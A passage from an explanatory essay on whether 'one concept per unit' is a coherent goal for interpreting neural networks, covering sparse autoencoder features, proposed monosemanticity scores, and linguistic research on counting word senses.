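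A commenter on the post replied that the choice doesn't matter, because the features for red squares, red circles and red triangles together have the same effects on later layers as a single feature for red. This is reasonable if every combination appears in the data. If green triangles never appeared, the SAE would have only eight features, with none for green triangles, whereas a network that reads colour and shape separately might handle them easily.

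Even the network's own variables can be hard to identify. In *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, the former interpretability researcher LawrenceC describes three successive accounts of the same component in a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). At first, LawrenceC and colleagues argued that it multiplied sines and cosines, without explaining how. LawrenceC later guessed that it computed each product $xy$ by approximating $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracting the second from the first. Further work found that it was approximating an integral.

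LawrenceC thinks the choice of features should often depend on the interpreter's purpose. In another example, a network sorts 20 pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. An interpreter could describe it with two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or 20 (one for each picture). Colour and shape might be the network's actual variables, but the four features are useful to someone who wants to test its behaviour on each kind of object.

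### A counter and a use

Smith's other main example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated an operation. The counter has a single purpose, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the text that activated a unit like this would probably find no common theme. Even the undiscovered chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues allowed for is a property of the input, which the counter need not be.

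A unit that holds the counter would fully meet the standard of one variable per unit, so the counter is not evidence that the target is incoherent. But the claim that every unit has a meaning in terms of input and output is false of any network that contains such counters. Smith did not present such a counter from a real network, and argued only that it would be surprising if no intermediate variables were like this.

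The nearest real case may come from looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped transformers to follow a path through a graph and name the node eight steps ahead. On some paths a network advanced mainly one step per loop, and on others mainly two. They kept the layers fixed and trained a linear map to alter the activations entering one extra loop. One version of the map made the network advance one more step with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two with 98.2%. The activations can therefore control which operation the layers perform next. However, Wu and colleagues did not isolate a counter, and the control came from a map they had trained.

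Smith also argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. This adapts a slogan from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who doubted that everything we call a "game" has a property in common. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found SAE features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the text that activated them most strongly, some of these features seemed to have a narrower role. Smith thinks they were still noun-number features within the relative-clause mechanism, whatever they did elsewhere.

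Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) give some support for looking at use, with a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. But if meaning is use, a unit is monosemantic exactly when it does the same job everywhere. The target is then coherent, and how many units meet it is an empirical question.

### Whether the target needs atomism

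The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod makes the charge of atomism most explicitly, in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026). Grindrod follows Fodor and Lepore in using "atomism" to mean that each unit has its meaning independently of what any other unit means. SAEs suggest this picture because training produces a fixed number of directions and a language model then labels each one. The result is a flat list with little information about how its entries are related.

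Grindrod also doubts that features are the parts from which word meanings are built. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical. We could reuse them to rebuild different words, but they would have nothing to do with what the words mean. Likewise, the fact that an SAE can reconstruct activations from its features doesn't show that those features are parts of meaning. Grindrod accepts that people can often interpret features, which gives them an advantage over the strips.

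But atomism in this sense is about where a unit's meaning comes from, while monosemanticity is about how many meanings it has. Grindrod prefers holism, the view that words and features have their meanings because of their relations to one another. A holist can still hold that each feature has one meaning, and so can reject atomism and keep the target. Grindrod's version even needs features to be countable, because it treats words and features as points in a web of similarities. Since there are infinitely many directions between any two features, Grindrod has to argue that most of them mean nothing. We shouldn't expect a third concept halfway between salt and air conditioning, for instance.

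### "More monosemantic"

Smith allows that one direction can be more monosemantic than a particular neuron, even if nobody can define a simple concept. Many researchers now treat monosemanticity as a matter of degree. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study how polysemanticity trades off against an SAE's accuracy and how few features it uses. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more stable units also tend to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE. That correlation would be surprising if the comparison reflected only the judge's taste.

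Comparisons don't always need an endpoint. One road can be longer than another even though there is no longest possible road. Some comparisons between units also hold however finely people divide concepts. Suppose that everything that activates unit A also activates unit B, but B responds to other things too. However we sort the inputs into concepts, any concept containing an input that activates A also contains one that activates B, so A can never cover more concepts than B. Even judges who disagreed about gates would therefore have to accept that a unit for cat faces is more monosemantic than the cat-and-car neuron on any list that separates cats from cars, and no less so on any other list.

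This leaves most pairs of units unranked. It can't compare a unit for dogs with a unit for errors in code, because neither responds to everything the other does. Researchers could rank units by counting how many concepts on an agreed list each one responds to, but the ranking would depend on the list.

The comparison also has an endpoint, a unit that responds to a single input. A greyhound unit ranks above a dog unit, a unit for one particular greyhound ranks above both, and a unit for one photograph of that greyhound ranks above all three. "More monosemantic" can rank some units without any agreement about what counts as one concept, but researchers don't want a dictionary of units that each respond to one photograph, so those who use it as a target still have to say where the narrowing should stop.

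## The case for keeping the target but stating its grain and role

One answer is that narrowing should stop once it no longer helps explain what the network does. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* includes this stopping rule in a repaired version of the target.

### Five criteria and a chicken unit

The paper identifies five criteria. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic because:

- the inputs that activate it are coherent;
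- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description covers its behaviour;
- it plays a single causal role in the network;
- nobody can divide it into smaller parts.

A hypothetical unit in a language model activates on the word "chicken" and nothing else. Of every 1,000 activations, 600 come from texts about food and 400 from texts about live birds. Its inputs are coherent in that they all contain the same word, but a recipe and a farm report have little else in common. The unit detects the word perfectly. If it were used to detect the bird, it would catch every use of the word with that meaning, but 60% of its activations would be false alarms. It also has a very short description, "the word 'chicken'", which covers both meanings.

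Those verdicts depend only on the text that activates the unit. Its causal role depends on what the rest of the network does with it, which could differ between two networks. In network A, the unit takes the same value in recipes and farm reports. Later layers use it only to keep track of which animal the text is about, and rely on other units to tell the two kinds of text apart. In network B, the unit takes the value 8 for food and 4 for birds, and later layers use the difference to choose between "oven" and "coop" as the next word. A researcher could tell the networks apart by copying the unit's value from a recipe into a farm report. This would change nothing in network A, but it would make network B predict "oven" where it had predicted "coop".

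The unit has one role in network A and apparently two in network B, where it identifies the animal and distinguishes the meat from the bird. Someone could still argue that it carries a single variable with three values (no chicken, bird and food).

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. Read literally, it rules out the unit in both networks, because anyone can sort the unit's activations into bird and food, or into roast and fried. The paper adopts a weaker condition, that dividing the unit must not improve the explanation *at the chosen grain*. In network A, separate units for bird and food would affect later layers in the same way, so dividing the unit would lengthen the explanation without predicting anything new. In network B, the division explains when the model outputs "oven" and when it outputs "coop", and that distinction remains even if we call the unit a three-valued variable.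 But a researcher who only wants to know how the model tracks animals can leave the unit whole in both networks.

### Evidence, intelligibility and monosemanticity itself

The paper mainly proposes that these criteria do three different jobs. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and it must meet the condition about further division.

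Coherent inputs and reliable detection seem best treated as evidence of monosemanticity, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A short description seems to belong with intelligibility, since its length depends on who is describing. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* gives the example of "tarouf", an Iranian form of ritual politeness. Persian has one word for it, while English needs several. A unit for tarouf would be no more monosemantic when examined by a Persian speaker than by an English speaker.

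This arrangement also allows for Smith's counter, which could meet both conditions that define monosemanticity even if its inputs had no common theme.

Zhang and Wang found two features that activate on different inputs but have similar effects on the model's output. The features come from an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One activates on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the features activated 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction at places where neither was active, both made the word "aim" more likely by similar amounts, and their effects on the model's output were almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.94).

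The inputs alone suggest two concepts, but the effects suggest that the SAE has split one variable between two features. The test used only 18 prompts of one type, so the features may behave differently on other prompts. Even if the result holds more widely, each feature could still be monosemantic. Zhang and Wang treat duplication as a separate fault, because "one concept per feature" doesn't imply "one feature per concept".

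### What counts as a variable of the network

The causal condition assumes that a network has variables to find, and researchers mean different things by that. LawrenceC, whose example of eggs and cubes could be described with two, four or 20 features, distinguishes three uses of the word "feature".

When asked to define features, researchers tend to call them the basic elements of the algorithm that the network implements, like the variables in a computer program. In practice, they usually mean noticeable properties of the input that the network represents, and whose representations can be altered to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In theoretical work, they often stipulate what the features are. Elhage and colleagues did this in their toy models, which received the features directly as inputs.

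These definitions conflict. Smith's counter could be a basic element of the algorithm without being a property of the input. Conversely, a direction for "red egg" could be a property of the input that researchers can manipulate, even if the network's algorithm handles colour and shape separately.

Stipulating the features avoids the conflict, and also makes monosemanticity easy to measure. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores a neuron by dividing its strongest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all of them:

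$$r = \frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h(F_j))} ,$$

where $h(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, for neurons that never activate.) A neuron that responds at strength 3 to cats and 1 to cars scores 0.75. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, and calls this threshold arbitrary. The list of features matters more. In network A, the chicken unit scores 1 if the list has a single entry for chicken, and 0.5 if it has separate entries for bird and food.

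When a discussion of features becomes confused, LawrenceC recommends asking what the network computes and which components a compact description would need for the purpose at hand. These questions are close to the two defining conditions, and the purpose sets the grain. But outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, LawrenceC knows of no features that researchers have definitively shown to be basic elements of an algorithm. For large language models, the causal condition is still more of a standard than an established result.

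*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can also refer to a single neuron or a component of a circuit. It treats these different uses as a disagreement about the right level of analysis that better terminology alone would not resolve.

### Scores that choose a criterion

Anyone who computes a monosemanticity score has to choose a criterion, and a way of deciding what counts as one concept. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, chose reliable detection. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) uses texts with labels that show whether a concept is present. A simple classifier finds the feature that best separates the two groups, with accuracy $a$. Removing that feature leaves the next best, with accuracy $a'$. If only one feature carried the concept, $a'$ would fall to 0.5, the same as guessing.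 The classifier then gets to use more features alongside the best one, and $g$ is the average gain in accuracy. The score is

$$\text{FMS} = a \times \frac{2(a-a') + (1-g)}{2} .$$

An ordinary SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B had an average score of 0.27 on data covering toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information. Härle and colleagues also trained a "guided" SAE, which uses the labels during training to assign each concept its own feature, and it scored 0.52. The ordinary SAE needed about 41 features on average to match the guided SAE's accuracy.

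If no feature carried any information about a concept, $a$ and $a'$ would both be 0.5 and $g$ would be 0, so the score would be 0.25, not 0. The ordinary SAE scores only just above this, but for a different reason. Its best feature reached an accuracy of 0.70, and the next best did almost as well.

FMS treats each label as one concept. Toxicity scored only 0.37 even in the guided SAE, and Härle and colleagues suggest that splitting it into concepts such as hate speech and profanity might help. They state that a feature can be monosemantic under one definition of a concept and polysemantic under another.

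FMS also depends on which texts *without* the concept are used. If the label were "chicken as food", the chicken unit in network A would look nearly perfect when the other texts were about random subjects, but would do no better than guessing when they were all about live chickens. Similarly, a feature that responded to both toxic language and Korean would score lower only if some of the non-toxic texts were in Korean. FMS is therefore better at testing whether a single feature captures a concept than whether that feature responds only to that concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also relies on labels, but compares how a unit's activations are distributed across different concepts.

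Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, judge a unit by how coherent its inputs are, which doesn't require labels. Their MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image model, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. If a chicken unit responds equally to two photographs of hens and two of roast dinners, and the similarity is 0.8 within each kind and 0.1 between them, the score is $(2 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.1)/6 \approx 0.33$. A unit that responded only to the hens would score 0.8.

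Pach and colleagues tested five layers of the image model CLIP. The best neuron in each scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary was no larger than the layer. They also showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 questions, the majority chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were close and 94% when they were furthest apart.

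This is good evidence that the score matches people's judgments of similarity, but similarity is what they were asked to judge. A unit that responded only to copies of a single photograph would score a perfect 1, higher than the dog-head neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to different views of one thing.

The choice of image model also matters, as Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found. The average similarity between two images is 0.52 according to CLIP but only 0.07 according to another model, DINOv3, and monosemanticity scores were higher when CLIP did the comparing. Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that similarity depends on shared and distinctive properties. They describe each image by the set of SAE features that are more active than usual.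 For two images with sets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + |A \setminus B| + |B \setminus A|} ,$$

the number of features the images share divided by the number that either has. A unit's score is the average similarity between images that activate it. If every image has ten active features, two hens that share six have a similarity of $6/14 \approx 0.43$, while a hen and a roast dinner that share one have a similarity of $1/19 \approx 0.05$.

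The idea is that a unit for bird wings will often be active alongside units for beaks and feathers. But a unit for red might be active on apples, buses and sunsets, and so get a low score, even if red is one of the network's own variables. In effect, this score treats a recurring kind of scene as one concept. The score also depends on the rest of the dictionary, so a unit's score could change even if the unit did not.

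Filus and Pokuciński compared their Tversky score with a causal test, in which they removed the SAE feature most relevant to a class of images and measured how much a classifier's accuracy on that class fell. They had 18 SAEs for each of three image models. The correlation between an SAE's average Tversky score and the fall in accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.84. Pach and colleagues' score had similar correlations, between 0.72 and 0.88. These results support treating coherent inputs as evidence about causal role. However, the correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that a high-scoring feature has only one role.

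Zhang and Wang's own score tests descriptions of features. One language model describes a feature, then another uses only that description to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the correct order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the rankings were correct 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for most activation, and 64.1% for the rest. An average over all features therefore slightly overstates how well the descriptions fit the features that matter most.

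### Allowing several descriptions

All these scores are higher when a unit has one concept. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) does not assume one concept per unit and gives each unit five descriptions. The method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and asks a language model to describe each group. A unit counts as more monosemantic if its five descriptions are similar. The descriptions of one SAE feature all concerned time, in different contexts. The descriptions of a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL were very different from one another, although earlier research had labelled the neuron "possibly monosemantic".

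To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then measured AUROC, the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than a random text does. Chance is 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives one description. But taking the best of five gives the new method an advantage, and the average of all five was only 0.65. For SAE features in another model, Gemma, even the best of the five scored lower than an existing single description, 0.54 compared with 0.62.

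Several descriptions can therefore reveal uses that one description misses, but they don't establish how many meanings a unit has, because Kopf and colleagues chose the number five. When they allowed more groups, the best description improved but the average got worse, because the method had begun to divide coherent patterns. *SPICE* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for fixing the number of groups by hand. Kopf and colleagues partly avoid the problem by scoring how similar the descriptions are instead of counting them. Seven people who rated eight units mostly agreed with those scores, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

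### Whether the analyst decides the answer

One objection is that analysts who choose the grain also decide whether a unit counts as monosemantic. Suppose a unit responds to both hate speech and swearing. A team could call it monosemantic at the grain of "toxicity" and polysemantic at a finer one. If the team may choose the grain after examining the unit, almost any unit can pass, including the cat-and-car neuron, which stands for one thing at the grain of "common subjects of photographs".

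Defenders can reply that every science has to fix a level of description. A chemist treats carbon as one element, while an archaeologist dating a bone has to distinguish carbon-14 from carbon-12. Both descriptions are correct, and the archaeologist's decision to distinguish them doesn't determine the bone's age. Similarly, a researcher may choose whether to explain why the model predicts "oven" or "coop". If they do, treating all of network B's chicken activations alike won't explain it, and that is a fact about the network.

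The causal condition also limits the choice of grain. If later layers combine the cat-and-car neuron with others to treat cats and cars differently, then "common subject of photographs" is not the variable they use, even if the analyst's categories are broad enough to include it.

The reply is convincing as long as researchers state the grain before they test the unit, and choose it for a reason other than making the unit pass. The purpose often determines the grain. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model is lying must distinguish that from the model writing dialogue for a character who lies. A unit that combined the two would be too coarse for this purpose, no matter how coherent its inputs looked.

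The comparison with chemistry is also weaker because chemists have well-tested laws for deciding which differences matter at each level, while interpretability researchers have few such laws. Features found with smaller dictionaries keep splitting in larger ones. Two researchers could agree on the grain and still disagree about the variables, as successive accounts of modular addition show. The repaired target would be clear, but researchers couldn't be sure whether a given unit had met it.

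The repair also limits the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. If monosemanticity depends on grain, such a list is complete only at a particular level of detail. A developer looking for deception may then need a different list from a developer looking for knowledge of chemical weapons.

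## Whether the senses of a word can be counted

Choosing a grain would be easier if meanings were already separate from one another. Dictionaries number the senses of a word, which suggests that word meanings are separate. If linguists can count senses without first deciding what the count is for, interpretability researchers might hope to count concepts in the same way. Otherwise, critics of monosemanticity can argue that "one meaning" can't serve as a standard for a unit, since it can't serve as one even for a word.

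### Three tests for a separate sense

To count senses, a linguist has to separate polysemy from vagueness. *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries* (Geeraerts, 1993) sorted the usual tests for this into logical, linguistic and definitional ones. "Port" has two senses under all of them, a harbour and a fortified wine.

Under the philosopher W. V. Quine's logical test, a word has more than one sense if it can be both clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. A bottle of Sandeman is a port in the sense of a wine, but not in the sense of a place where ships dock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "uncle", by contrast, covers both mothers' brothers and fathers' brothers, and no reading of the word excludes a mother's brother.

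The linguistic test uses sentences that mention a word once but apply it twice. "The ship passed the port, and so did the bartender" can mean that both went by a harbour, or that both handed someone the wine. It can't mean one of each, except as a pun. Linguists call this clash zeugma and treat it as a sign that the word has two senses. "A port" can describe both a vintage wine and a blended one without a clash, so the word is merely vague about blending.

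The definitional test, which goes back to Aristotle, counts how many definitions a word needs. Each definition must cover as much as possible without including what other words name, which is the standard Geeraerts held Ruhl to. For "port", the definition "sweet fortified wine from Portugal" covers both vintage and blended port, so they don't need separate definitions. A definition that also covered harbours would have to be something like "thing", which excludes nothing, so "port" needs two definitions.

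The tests disagree about "dog", which can mean the species or only its males. In a later chapter, *Sense individuation*, Geeraerts points out that someone can say that Lady, a female, is a dog (the species) but not a dog (a male). By the logical test, "dog" therefore has two senses. By the definitional test it has only one, because a definition of the species already covers the males. The linguistic test also did not find two senses, according to Dunbar's summary of Geeraerts's results, in *Schema and salience in cognitive linguistics*.

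### How context changes the result

A single test can also give contradictory results for the same word. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd, which suggests that "dissertation" has one sense for the text and another for the paper. But "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking though yellowed with age" sounds natural, which suggests a single sense. The word is the same in both sentences, but the second gives the reader a reason to think of text and paper together, since it contrasts how well they have lasted.

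The linguist David Tuggy found the same thing with "paint", in an example that Trott and Bergen retell. Suppose I am painting a portrait while Ben paints stripes on a road. "I'm painting and so is Ben" sounds like a joke, which suggests that the two activities involve different senses of the word. But "When I paint, I try to get the colour on evenly, and so does Jane" sounds fine even if Jane paints road stripes, because the sentence is about spreading colour, which both activities involve.

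Geeraerts concluded that the distinction between polysemy and vagueness is unstable, because two uses of a word can have different meanings from one point of view and share a single vague meaning from another. He therefore thought that linguists should stop treating meanings as objects that words contain, and should instead treat meaning as dependent on a process of interpretation.

An example from the linguist Alan Cruse, which Geeraerts discusses, illustrates the problem with counting senses. "John likes blondes and racehorses" sounds normal. So does pairing racehorses with fast cars, cars with elegant clothes, clothes with aftershave, aftershave with vintage port, and port with marshmallows. But "John likes blondes and marshmallows" sounds odd.

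To count the senses of "like", we would have to sort its uses into groups, with two uses in the same group exactly when they share a sense. If the test groups liking blondes with liking racehorses, and liking racehorses with liking cars, all three belong in one group. Continuing along the chain puts all seven uses in that group, yet the test separates the first from the last. No sorting can match all of these results, so we can't use the test to count the senses. Cruse thought it made no sense to ask how many senses "like" has, and described its meaning as a "seamless fabric".

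### Clear cases

Dunbar defends the distinction between ambiguity and vagueness. He accepts that the definitional test is unreliable, but argues that linguists can keep the other two if they apply them only to what a word denotes, not to what a speaker uses it to refer to. In an example that Falkum and Vicente repeat in their survey *Polysemy*, a waiter who says that the ham sandwich wants his bill is referring to a customer, but "ham sandwich" doesn't ordinarily denote customers. Dunbar adds that the tests rely on people's reflections about their own understanding, and that the mind may distinguish one sense from two even if those reflections are unreliable.

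This is a fair defence of the distinction, but it doesn't provide a better way to count senses. Someone still has to decide whether "dissertation" denotes two kinds of thing or one kind that speakers refer to in two ways.

Tuggy is one of the linguists who place ambiguity and vagueness on a continuum. In his account, a speaker may have learned a word's general meaning, several specific meanings, or both. The word is vague when the general meaning is well established and the specific ones aren't, and ambiguous when the reverse is true. "Paint" lies between the two, so context can make either the general meaning or the specific ones more prominent.

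Dunbar built a computer model of this account. The model compares each new use of a word with the concepts it has stored. If the use is similar enough to the closest concept, the model adds it to that concept and adjusts the concept slightly. Otherwise, it creates a new concept. A setting called "vigilance" determines how similar the use must be. In *Adaptive Resonance Theory as a model of polysemy and vagueness* (2012), Dunbar tested the model on words such as "pad", "line" and "bank".

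A simplified version shows how the setting affects the count. Four uses of "paint" lie on a line, with oil portraits at 0, watercolours at 1, road stripes at 4 and make-up at 6, and each concept lies at the average of its uses. If a use can join a concept up to 5 away, the model produces one sense. A limit of 3 gives two senses, 1.5 gives three, and 0.5 gives four. If the uses of "port" lie further apart, with two wines at 0 and 1 and two harbours at 20 and 21, the model produces exactly two senses for any limit from 1 up to almost 19.5.

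Counting senses is therefore possible for some words, even if not for all. As Trott and Bergen say, the distinction between ambiguity and vagueness isn't invalid just because some cases are hard to classify. But in this model, a word has a stable count only if its uses fall into groups that are far apart. Most such words are homonyms, and the senses of ordinary polysemous words remain hard to count.

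### Senses for a purpose

Lexicographers have to settle the hard cases anyway, because readers expect a numbered list of senses. The lexicographer Sue Atkins said in 1994 that she didn't believe in word senses. The computational linguist Adam Kilgarriff used her remark as the title of *I don't believe in word senses* (1997), which argues that senses exist only relative to a purpose. Patrick Hanks, also a lexicographer, raised the same doubt in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (2000), after more than 30 years of writing and editing definitions.

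Kilgarriff was writing about computer programs that choose the right sense for each word in a text, usually from a dictionary's list. He had several complaints about the tests meant to justify such lists. Linguists usually demonstrate them on words where everyone already knows the answer, and there is little evidence that they help elsewhere. Finding a sentence that avoids zeugma can also take ingenuity, so a more inventive linguist will find fewer senses. And nobody had carefully checked whether people agree about which sentences sound odd. The dissertation example supports this last complaint, since Falkum and Vicente print the odd sentence with "though" where Geeraerts has "and", so in their version only the word "still" separates the odd sentence from the acceptable one.

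Kilgarriff proposed starting from what lexicographers do. They collect examples of a word from a large body of text, sort them into clusters of similar uses, work out what the uses in each cluster have in common, and write a definition. The examples are the basic data, and a sense is an abstraction from a cluster. Which clusters become senses depends on who is sorting the examples and for what purpose.

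His main example is "handbag". The British National Corpus, a collection of British texts, contained 715 uses of the word and its derivatives, about 97% with the ordinary meaning. In some of the rest, a handbag was a weapon, often wielded by Margaret Thatcher or old ladies. In others, "handbag" meant a genre of dance music, named after women who danced around their handbags at discos. A general dictionary can leave these uses out because they are too rare or too easy to work out, but a dictionary for music journalists in the 1990s would have needed to include the genre.

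The example shows that a purpose determines which senses are worth listing. Kilgarriff's further claim, that without a purpose there are no senses, is harder to support. The music genre was a distinct use of "handbag" whether or not any dictionary recorded it. How tightly a word's uses cluster is a fact about those uses, at least once someone has chosen a measure of similarity. Kilgarriff himself treats homonyms as a limiting case. Almost anyone reading a sentence about a pike, whatever their purpose, needs to know whether it is the fish or the weapon.

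His view is more convincing for words whose clusters are less separate. Kilgarriff also observed that the more text one examines, the more senses one finds, although the most common sense usually accounts for much of the data. If so, even a lexicographer with a fixed purpose has no natural point to stop adding senses.

### Letting readers give several answers

People who label word senses for research usually have to choose the sense that fits best. That is awkward for a word like "sanction", which can mean a punishment or an endorsement. Kilgarriff quotes a sentence that lists sanction among the functions of religion, next to both vindication and enforcement. The reader doesn't need to decide between punishment and endorsement, and may understand something like "control".

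Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009), in *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages*, let people judge a word's meaning without choosing a single sense. In one experiment, people rated how well each of a word's senses in the WordNet dictionary applied to a use of the word, so they could rate several senses highly. In the other, they judged how similar in meaning two uses of a word were, without a list of senses.

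The ratings correlated with the single labels that other people had chosen for earlier collections, so they were not just noise. But Erk and colleagues say the way people used the ratings weakens the case for clear-cut boundaries between senses. Both sets of ratings also correlated with the overlap between the substitutes people suggest for a word in different sentences, a measure that doesn't involve senses. For "sanction", someone might suggest "penalty" in one sentence and "approval" in another, while uses that fall in between might share some suggestions.

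These results count against the assumption that each use of a word has exactly one sense from the WordNet list. They are weaker evidence that senses have no boundaries. If WordNet divides words in the wrong places, several of its senses would fit a single use even if speakers had a few well-separated senses of their own. A rating scale also encourages intermediate answers. *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, a follow-up by the same researchers, presents their schemes as a way to compare computer representations of meaning that already no longer assigned each use a single best sense.

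### Experiments on speakers

Whether speakers have separate senses is partly a psychological question, and psychologists can use priming to investigate it without asking anyone what a word means. Hearing a word primes related words, which means people recognise them faster. "Bank" at first primes both "river" and "money", but if the sentence favours one meaning, only the word related to that meaning is still primed after about 50 to 200 milliseconds.

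Kilgarriff describes an experiment by John Williams that looked for this pattern in a polysemous word. "Firm" can mean solid or strict. The word primed "solid" even when the context favoured "strict", but it did not prime "strict" when the context favoured "solid". This asymmetry would be unexpected if the two senses were equal and independent entries in a mental dictionary.

Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy's experiments in 2001 gave more support to separate entries. In one task, people judged whether phrases made sense. After "daily paper", they were faster and more accurate on "liberal paper", which also refers to a newspaper, than on "shredded paper". In a memory task, people who had seen "wrapping paper" were better at recognising "paper" in "shredded paper" than in "liberal paper". Klein and Murphy concluded that people store related senses separately, much as they store the unrelated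 meanings of a homonym.

Falkum and Vicente report several reasons to be cautious. The experiments mixed nouns, verbs and adjectives, and some of the words were doubtful examples of polysemy. The material and the newspaper are also rather distant senses of "paper". Stephani Foraker and Murphy later found that some polysemous words behaved like homonyms, but that closer senses, such as an animal and its meat, seemed to help each other.

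Steven Frisson repeated the task with nouns like "book" that can mean either a physical object or its content. People were again slower when the sense changed between phrases. But how common each sense was made no difference, whereas people usually find the more common meaning of a homonym easier. Being slower after a change of sense therefore doesn't prove that people choose from a stored list of senses.

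People might also be slower with "shredded paper" after "daily paper" than with "liberal paper" simply because the contexts are less similar, even if there is no boundary between senses.

### Boundary or distance

The psychologist Jeffrey Elman proposed that there is no mental dictionary. Instead, a word is a cue that moves the mind through a continuous space of possible states, and where it leads depends on what came before. The effect of "runs" differs slightly between "the boy runs" and "the cheetah runs", and differs more in "the clock runs". On this view, a "sense" is just a convenient name for a region of the space that the mind often visits.

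Trott and Bergen set out to test this account, whose strictest version they call "pure exemplar theory", against four others. Two of the four assume a mental dictionary. In "sense enumeration", every sense has its own entry, even if it is related to others. In "core representation", related senses share an entry and people derive them from it, for example by rule, while homonyms have separate entries. Trott and Bergen added two hybrid theories, in which senses exist and distort a continuous space by pulling uses of the same sense together and pushing uses of different senses apart. One of these, "hybrid+", also treats homonyms differently from polysemous words.

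The theories predict different effects on how easily people move from one use of a word to another:

| Theory | Crossing a sense boundary adds difficulty | Distance between contexts adds difficulty | The boundary matters more for homonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense enumeration | Yes | No | No |
| Core representation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pure exemplar | No | Yes | No |
| Hybrid | Yes | Yes | No |
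| Hybrid+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(One passage in the paper denies the last prediction for core representation, but the outcome of the experiments is the same either way.)

The first experiment used 104 words, of which 30 were homonyms and 74 were polysemous. Each word appeared in four short sentences, two for each of two senses. For "lamb", people might read "They liked the marinated lamb" followed by a sentence about a roasted lamb (the same sense) or a friendly lamb (a different sense). They pressed a key to say whether each sentence made sense, and nonsensical sentences with other words kept them attentive. The sense boundaries came from the Merriam-Webster and Oxford English dictionaries.

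To measure distance, Trott and Bergen used BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. For the vectors $u$ and $v$ of "lamb" in two sentences, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} ,$$

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The 180 students in the analysis judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed. Their correct answers took an average of 1,068 milliseconds with the same sense and 1,159 with a different one.

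These averages alone don't rule out Elman's account, since a change of sense usually comes with a larger change of context. Trott and Bergen therefore compared statistical models with and without sense boundary and distance as factors. Adding whether a pair crossed a sense boundary to a model that already included distance improved its predictions of both speed and accuracy, which counts against pure exemplar theory. Adding distance to a model that already included the boundary improved its predictions of speed but not accuracy, which counts against both dictionary theories. The boundary had no reliably larger effect for homonyms than for polysemous words.

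People were less accurate on sentences with homonyms even on the first sentence of a pair, before any change of sense, so some of those sentences may have been harder. A second experiment, with 187 students and the same materials, controlled for how difficult each sentence was when it came first. The effects of boundary and distance appeared again, and there was still no sign that the boundary mattered more for homonyms.

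Trott and Bergen favour the simpler hybrid theory, although they can't exclude hybrid+. In a further analysis of only same-sense pairs, distance still predicted how long people took to respond, so the uses of a sense don't all reduce to a single point. The uses of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "roasted lamb" are closer together than their contexts alone would suggest, but they remain distinct.

### What the old model might have missed

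The case for boundaries depends on how well BERT measures distance in meaning. BERT was trained only on text, so its measure may miss differences that people know from experience, such as what a lamb looks like and how its meat tastes. If so, the dictionary's boundaries may only be making up for that omission.

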